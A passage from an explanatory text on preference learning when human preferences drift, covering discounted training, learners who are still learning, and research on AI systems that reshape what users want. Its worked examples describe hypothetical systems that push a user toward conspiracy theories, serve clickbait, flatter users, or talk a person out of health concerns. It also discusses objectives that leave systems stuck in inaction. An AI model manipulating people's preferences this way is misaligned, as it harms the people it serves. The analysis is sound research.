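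Some participants relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have grown tired, in which case a system should probably ignore the change, or they may have worked out what they thought mattered most. Keswani and colleagues conclude that designers can rarely tell which happened from choices alone, and need to ask people for their reasons too.

Timing can partly separate the two explanations. If someone gives their less usual answer 10% of the time at random, two answers to the same question differ 18% of the time, whether they are ten minutes or ten days apart. If answers from different days differ more often than answers from the same day, random error can't be the whole explanation. But a bad mood that lasts for one session would produce the same pattern as a change of values.

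How long people take to answer may also provide evidence. People usually choose quickly when they have a clear preference and slowly when the options are nearly tied. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) reports a proof that adding response times makes it possible to identify the reward when a model has to adapt to preferences it has not seen before. Keswani and colleagues also found that people who took longer over the repeated cases were somewhat less consistent, as one would expect if those cases were near ties for them.

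### The smallest change that fits

A learner that allows for changing tastes still has to decide how much change to infer. The economists Abi Adams, Richard Blundell, Martin Browning and Ian Crawford developed a method to find the smallest change in tastes needed to explain a record of purchases. They used it to study how much of the change in smoking was due to prices and how much to tastes.

On Tuesday, the shopper from the earlier example bought 3 units of fruit and 6 of bread, although 2 of fruit and 7 of bread would have cost £1 less. On Wednesday, the shopper bought 2 of fruit and 7 of bread, although Tuesday's basket would have cost £1 less. If a pound saved is worth the same on both days, the value of swapping a unit of fruit for a unit of bread must have risen by at least £2, from at most −£1 on Tuesday to at least £1 on Wednesday.

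In the journey example, the smallest change in w that fits the three choices is 0.1, but a traveller whose weight went from 0.4 to 0.9 would have made the same choices. A learner that took 0.1 as its estimate would be guessing, much like one that adopts the simplest weight. A cautious learner would conclude only that w rose by at least 0.1, if the traveller made no mistakes.

If a person's preferences can change without limit, each choice is evidence only about what the person wanted when they made it. The learner could not use yesterday's choices to book today's journey. A designer therefore has to assume some limit on change, just as a designer who allows for mistakes has to limit how many the person can make.

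### Letting old evidence expire

Suppose w can change by at most 0.02 per step, where a step might be a week. If the person's choices show that w is between 0.333 and 0.6, then five steps later the learner can only be sure that it is between 0.233 and 0.7, since w may have moved by up to 0.1 in either direction.

With this correction, the third choice just fits if it came five steps after the other two, and w must then be exactly 0.7. If it had come only three steps later, the interval would have reached only 0.66, and the choice would have meant that the traveller had made a mistake or had changed faster than assumed.

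The learner's conclusions can now lapse without new evidence. It could rank (5, 1) above (1, 2) because w was above 1/5. That ranking is still justified after six steps, but after seven the lower limit on w is 0.193, which is below 1/5, so the learner has to withdraw it. After 20 steps the interval covers every weight from 0 to 1.

New questions can offset this. Suppose the traveller makes no errors and each answer halves the interval. If the learner asks one question per step, the width just after each answer settles at 0.04, because drift adds 0.04 between questions and the next answer removes the same amount. If it asks one question every ten steps, the width settles at 0.4. With fixed preferences, the same questions would keep shrinking the interval toward zero.

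By the same reasoning, the approved set under the smallest-set rule shrinks between approvals. If each limit of the acceptable temperature range can move by 0.1 degrees a week, approvals from 19 to 22 degrees justify only 20 to 21 after ten weeks, and no temperature at all after more than fifteen. The learner keeps its guarantee, but the person has to keep renewing their approvals.

### How far back to look

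When answers contain random errors, a learner needs many answers, and some will be old. A simple solution is to use only the last W answers. A larger W averages out the errors better but includes more outdated answers.

Let v be the drift per answer. The average answer in the window is about W/2 steps old, so drift causes an error of about vW/2. Random error falls as s/√W, where s is the standard error from one answer. The total is

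vW/2 + s/√W.

The total is smallest when lengthening the window adds as much drift error as it removes random error:

v/2 = s/(2W^(3/2)), and therefore W = (s/v)^(2/3).

Substituting this value gives a total error of 1.5 × s^(2/3) × v^(1/3), which grows with the cube root of the drift rate.

For the noisy comparisons of (9, 1) and (1, 8) discussed earlier, s is about 0.13. If w drifts by 0.001 per answer, the best window is about 26 answers and the total error is about 0.04. If the drift were eight times slower, the best window would be four times as long and the error half as large. In either case, including older answers would make the estimate worse.

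If the answers contain no errors, the uncertainty from having few examples falls as 1/W, and the same calculation gives an error proportional to the square root of v. David Helmbold and Philip Long proved in 1994 that a learner can track a drifting concept with about this error, up to a logarithmic factor, and that for some classes of concepts, including boxes, no learner can do better.

All these methods require an estimate of v. A learner that assumes too little drift will draw conclusions that are no longer true, and one that assumes too much will discard useful evidence.

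### Drift in language-model training

Developers often train language models on comparisons collected over months or years. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2024) adapts direct preference optimisation to such data by gradually reducing the weight of old comparisons. A comparison from time t has the weight γ^(T − t − 1) at the current time T, where γ is between 0 and 1. When γ is 0.95, a comparison counts half as much as one made about 14 steps later.

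Suppose people's ranking of two answers reversed 20 steps ago in a record of 100 steps. If people compared the pair equally often throughout, 80% of the comparisons favour the old ranking. Ordinary training learns the old ranking and treats the new one as noise, and a method that corrects flipped labels might do the same with more confidence. With γ at 0.95, the last 20 steps get about 65% of the weight, so training learns the new ranking. If the reversal happened only ten steps ago, the new ranking gets about 40% of the weight, and training still learns the old one.

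Son and colleagues first tested the method on artificial data in which preferences shifted gradually during the middle third of 100 steps. Discounting and a sliding window both did much better than ordinary training, and they reached similar accuracy in the end. They then trained Llama-2-7b, a language model released in 2023, on three kinds of simulated drift:

- Survey answers shifted gradually from the opinions of people in the United States to those of people in Germany, Japan or Brazil. The discounted method predicted more than 60% of current preferences correctly, while ordinary methods managed about 55%.
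- The labels came from one reward model up to a certain date and from another afterwards. When the change was recent and affected most pairs, the discounted method was up to 20 percentage points more accurate.
- The standard for labelling changed gradually from helpfulness to safety. The discounted method was more than 10 points better.

Adding the date to each prompt so that the model could learn the trend made little difference. When preferences didn't change, discounting did as well as ordinary training.

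These tests show that discounting works when the newest preferences are the right target. The drift was artificial, though. In the experiments on helpfulness and safety, the researchers also chose γ using the date of the change, which a developer usually wouldn't know.

Son and colleagues also prove a bound, for a simplified class of models, on how far the learned policy falls short of the best one. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the bound is proportional to d√B/n^(1/4), where d is the number of features, B is the total amount of drift and n is the number of comparisons. With a fixed amount of drift, halving the bound takes 16 times as much data. If preferences drift at a steady rate, B grows in proportion to n, and the bound gets worse as data accumulate. The window calculation suggests that the actual error would level off, so the bound is probably too loose in that case.

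### People who are still learning what they like

People's choices can change even if their preferences don't. Somebody new to films may try comedies, westerns and horror before discovering that they enjoy thrillers most. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) ask what a system can infer from watching such a person. The system observes each choice but not how much the person enjoyed it.

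The first assumption is only that the viewer is a *no-regret learner*, meaning that the average gap per film between how well the viewer does and how well they would have done by always choosing the best genre approaches zero over time. Many ways of learning satisfy this weak assumption. With it alone, the system can find out which genre is best but can learn nothing reliable about the others.

The proof uses a viewer who picks a thriller every night. Thrillers might be worth 1 point and everything else 0, or all genres might be equally good. The viewer behaves identically and has no regret under both rewards, so any prediction the system makes will be wrong by a fixed amount every night under at least one of them. An agreement learner could assert that thrillers are at least as good as anything else, but would have to abstain from comparing westerns with comedies.

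The system can easily find the best genre by assuming each night that the viewer's previous choice was the best one. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a system that follows this guess loses at most 1 point more in total than the viewer loses while learning. With several states, the same approach finds the preferred action in each, and the extra loss is at most 1 point per state.

With a stronger assumption, the system can recover the whole reward function up to an added constant. The assumption is that the viewer chooses as Boltzmann rationality predicts, with errors of a known size, based on their current estimates of how good each genre is, and that these estimates approach the truth quickly enough. The system then treats the share of nights spent on each genre as if the viewer had already finished learning. If thrillers are truly 1 point better than comedies, an experienced viewer with errors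 of size 1 picks them 73% of the time. If a new viewer split the first 100 nights evenly and then chose like the experienced one, the system would infer an advantage of 0.89 points after 1,000 nights and 0.99 after 10,000.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that the Boltzmann model doesn't describe people's limitations well. It also doesn't account for deliberate exploration, such as watching a western to find out whether westerns are any good. They conjecture that a system can match the viewer's choice probabilities at a similar rate when the viewer is a Boltzmann learner.

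A method that discounts old choices would handle this viewer reasonably well, because the early choices reflect ignorance. But it would wrongly infer that the viewer's tastes had changed, and an assistant might then miss a chance to help. The assistant could have recommended a thriller on the first night to a viewer who was still learning, whereas a viewer whose tastes really changed would not have wanted one then.

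Ratings collected during a conversation have a similar weakness. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) argues that such judgements can be incomplete or misleading when the consequences of an answer come later. Someone may rate career advice highly on Monday and regret following it by the end of the year, even though what they want from a career hasn't changed.

### When the system causes the change

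The system itself may change what people want, and then it matters which preferences the designers tell it to satisfy. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the Markov decision process to cover this by adding the person's *cognitive state* θ, which includes anything that affects how the person evaluates events, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, and the system's actions can change θ.

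In their main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. At first Bob scores this as −100 points. Once he has seen them, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and scores each further one as +100. If the system leaves him alone, he returns to his original views. A system that maximises Bob's reward as he judges it at each moment will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead, because −100 + 100 + 100 is more than the 0 points from leaving him alone.

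Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version for a person with two possible sets of preferences. If the system can earn more reward per step from the changed person than from the original one, and the change is permanent, then a system with a long enough planning horizon will always cause the change. The extra reward at every later step eventually outweighs the one-time loss of reward from changing the person's preferences.

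Short horizons don't solve the problem either. A recommender that looks only one step ahead will choose clickbait, which gets a click now and makes users distrust its recommendations later. With a longer horizon, it would avoid clickbait.

They compare eight answers to the question of whose preferences should count:

| Objective | Preferences that judge the system's actions | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
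| Real-time reward | Those the person has at each moment | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | Those the person has at the end | Ignores all earlier objections to the influence |
| Initial reward | Those the person had at the start | Can lock them in, or make the later person miserable |
| Natural shifts | Those the person would have had without the system | Can still reward influence, and forgoes help in improving on them |
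| Constrained real-time | Those at each moment, if they develop as they would have without the system | Often allows only inaction |
| Myopic reward | Those at the current moment, looking one step ahead | Allows influence such as clickbait, and limits what the system can do |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designers consider correct | Designers must choose it, and the system may still push people away from it |
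| ParetoUD | All the preferences the person could come to have | Often allows only inaction |

Each objective either permits influence that people may not want or is too cautious to be useful in many settings. Carroll and colleagues argue that common training methods already resemble some of the riskier objectives. Recommender systems that learn from clicks come close to real-time reward. Language models trained on people's judgements of finished answers come close to final reward, which may help explain why such models sometimes flatter their users.

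The examples are very simple, so they prove that each objective can fail, but not how often it would fail with real people. More data about the person wouldn't remove the difficulty, because the system in the model already knows every reward function and how its actions change them. The numbers also don't determine which influence is acceptable. If the same numbers described exercise instead of conspiracy theories, and Bob hated it at first but was glad of it later, many people would want the system to go ahead.

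### Learning without steering the result

In 2020 Stuart Armstrong, Jan Leike, Laurent Orseau and Shane Legg proposed a requirement for systems that learn a reward while acting on it. If a system can influence what it will learn, it may steer towards a reward that is easy to satisfy. Suppose an assistant will ask Alice next month whether she wants healthy meals or fast food, and will then serve whichever she names. Its expected reward is 6 points if she says healthy meals and 10 if she says fast food, so it has an incentive to talk her out of her worries about her health if it can.

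"Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online" calls a learning process *unriggable* if the system's actions can't change the reward it expects to learn. The process is *uninfluenceable* if it treats the reward as a fact about the world that the system can discover but not alter. The paper proves that every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable. Without these properties, a system may choose an action that is worse than an available alternative under every reward it is considering.

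If a person's preferences can change, the designers must still decide which fact the system should learn. It could be what Alice wanted on the first day, or what she would have come to want if the system had never existed. These two options are the initial-reward and natural-shifts objectives in the table above, so they have the same weaknesses.

The requirement stops a system from choosing its own goal, but the system can still change the person while pursuing that goal. Another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, shows this. Derek wants above all to be a poet, but he would hate it if he became one. A system that learns his initial ambition can't alter its own goal, so the learning is uninfluenceable. The system will still encourage him to become a poet and keep him one, although he will then be unhappy at every step.

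### Preferences that form during the interaction

A person may have no fixed preferences to learn. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) draw on research in psychology and economics to argue that people often construct preferences when they have to choose. In well-known experiments, people judged a medical treatment more favourably when told its survival rate than when told the equivalent death rate. If preferences are constructed in this way, the questions a cautious learner asks to resolve disagreement among its hypotheses may partly create the preferences they are meant to reveal.

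Kanwal and Tran therefore propose that designers should control how a system influences people instead of trying to prevent influence. The system would maximise its estimate of the person's well-being, subject to limits on how it may affect them. It must not create too much conflict between the person's short-term wants and deeper values, and the person must be able to endorse the outcome in hindsight. It must not shift the person's preferences too far from a baseline or make their relevant factual beliefs less accurate. When it is unsure what the person wants, it should keep their options open.

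The second condition judges the outcome by the person's final preferences. On its own, it would have the same weakness as the final-reward objective, because a system could satisfy it by changing the person until they approved. The limit on shifting preferences has to prevent this, so how designers define that limit matters a great deal.

As Kanwal and Tran write it, the limit adds up the distance from the baseline at every step. If a system moves the traveller's w from 0.5 to 0.6 in five equal steps, and w would otherwise have stayed at 0.5, the distances add up to 0.02 + 0.04 + 0.06 + 0.08 + 0.10 = 0.30. Each later step adds another 0.1, even if the system does nothing more. Their formula for a second limit caps the distance from the baseline at each step, although they describe it as controlling the speed of change. It would therefore forbid a large change however slow, including one a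 good teacher might bring about over several years.

They leave others to specify the measures of distance, the size of the limits and the baseline. They suggest comparing an educational system's influence with that of a human tutor, which would allow much more change than comparing it with no teaching.

### Acting only where earlier and later preferences agree

The last objective in the table, ParetoUD, comes closest to the agreement rule. It allows only policies that are at least as good as inaction under every cognitive state the person could reach. Among these it selects one that can't be improved for one state without making it worse for another. ParetoUD resembles the status-quo rule, with the person's possible selves in place of the learner's hypotheses. Carroll and colleagues show that each of the other seven objectives can lead to a policy that is worse than inaction for at least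 one possible self.

If the learner relies only on what the traveller's past and present preferences agree on, it can still conclude that (5, 1) is better than (1, 2), because this holds both for the earlier weight, between 1/3 and 3/5, and for the current one, which is at least 0.7. But it can't book (2, 1) instead of (1, 3), because the earlier traveller preferred (1, 3), even though today's traveller prefers (2, 1) by between 0.1 and 1 point. If the change came from a new job, deferring to the earlier preference gives the traveller a trip they now like less, with no obvious benefit. If it came from months of advertisements for express trains that the booking system itself displayed, the earlier preference seems a better guide.

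ParetoUD is stricter than this, because it also counts selves that the person could become but never will. Suppose Mia wants piano lessons and would enjoy them, but a tutoring system could also turn her into someone who resents practicing. That possible Mia would prefer no lessons, so the system may not teach the actual Mia. In Bob's case too, ParetoUD allows only inaction.

Kanwal and Tran object that such a rule would often recommend doing nothing in practice. Strictly, it recommends inaction only where the person's possible selves disagree about every alternative, and Carroll and colleagues suggest that designers in that position should consider whether to build the system at all. Designers could make the rule less strict by counting only preferences that the person has held or would have reached without the system. But they would then have to defend their choice of which preferences to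 count, and the rule was supposed to make that unnecessary.

Inaction may not be neutral either. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, Alice asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, and later tells it to ignore that instruction and order her a burger. If the assistant does nothing because the two instructions conflict, the outcome is the one she first asked for.
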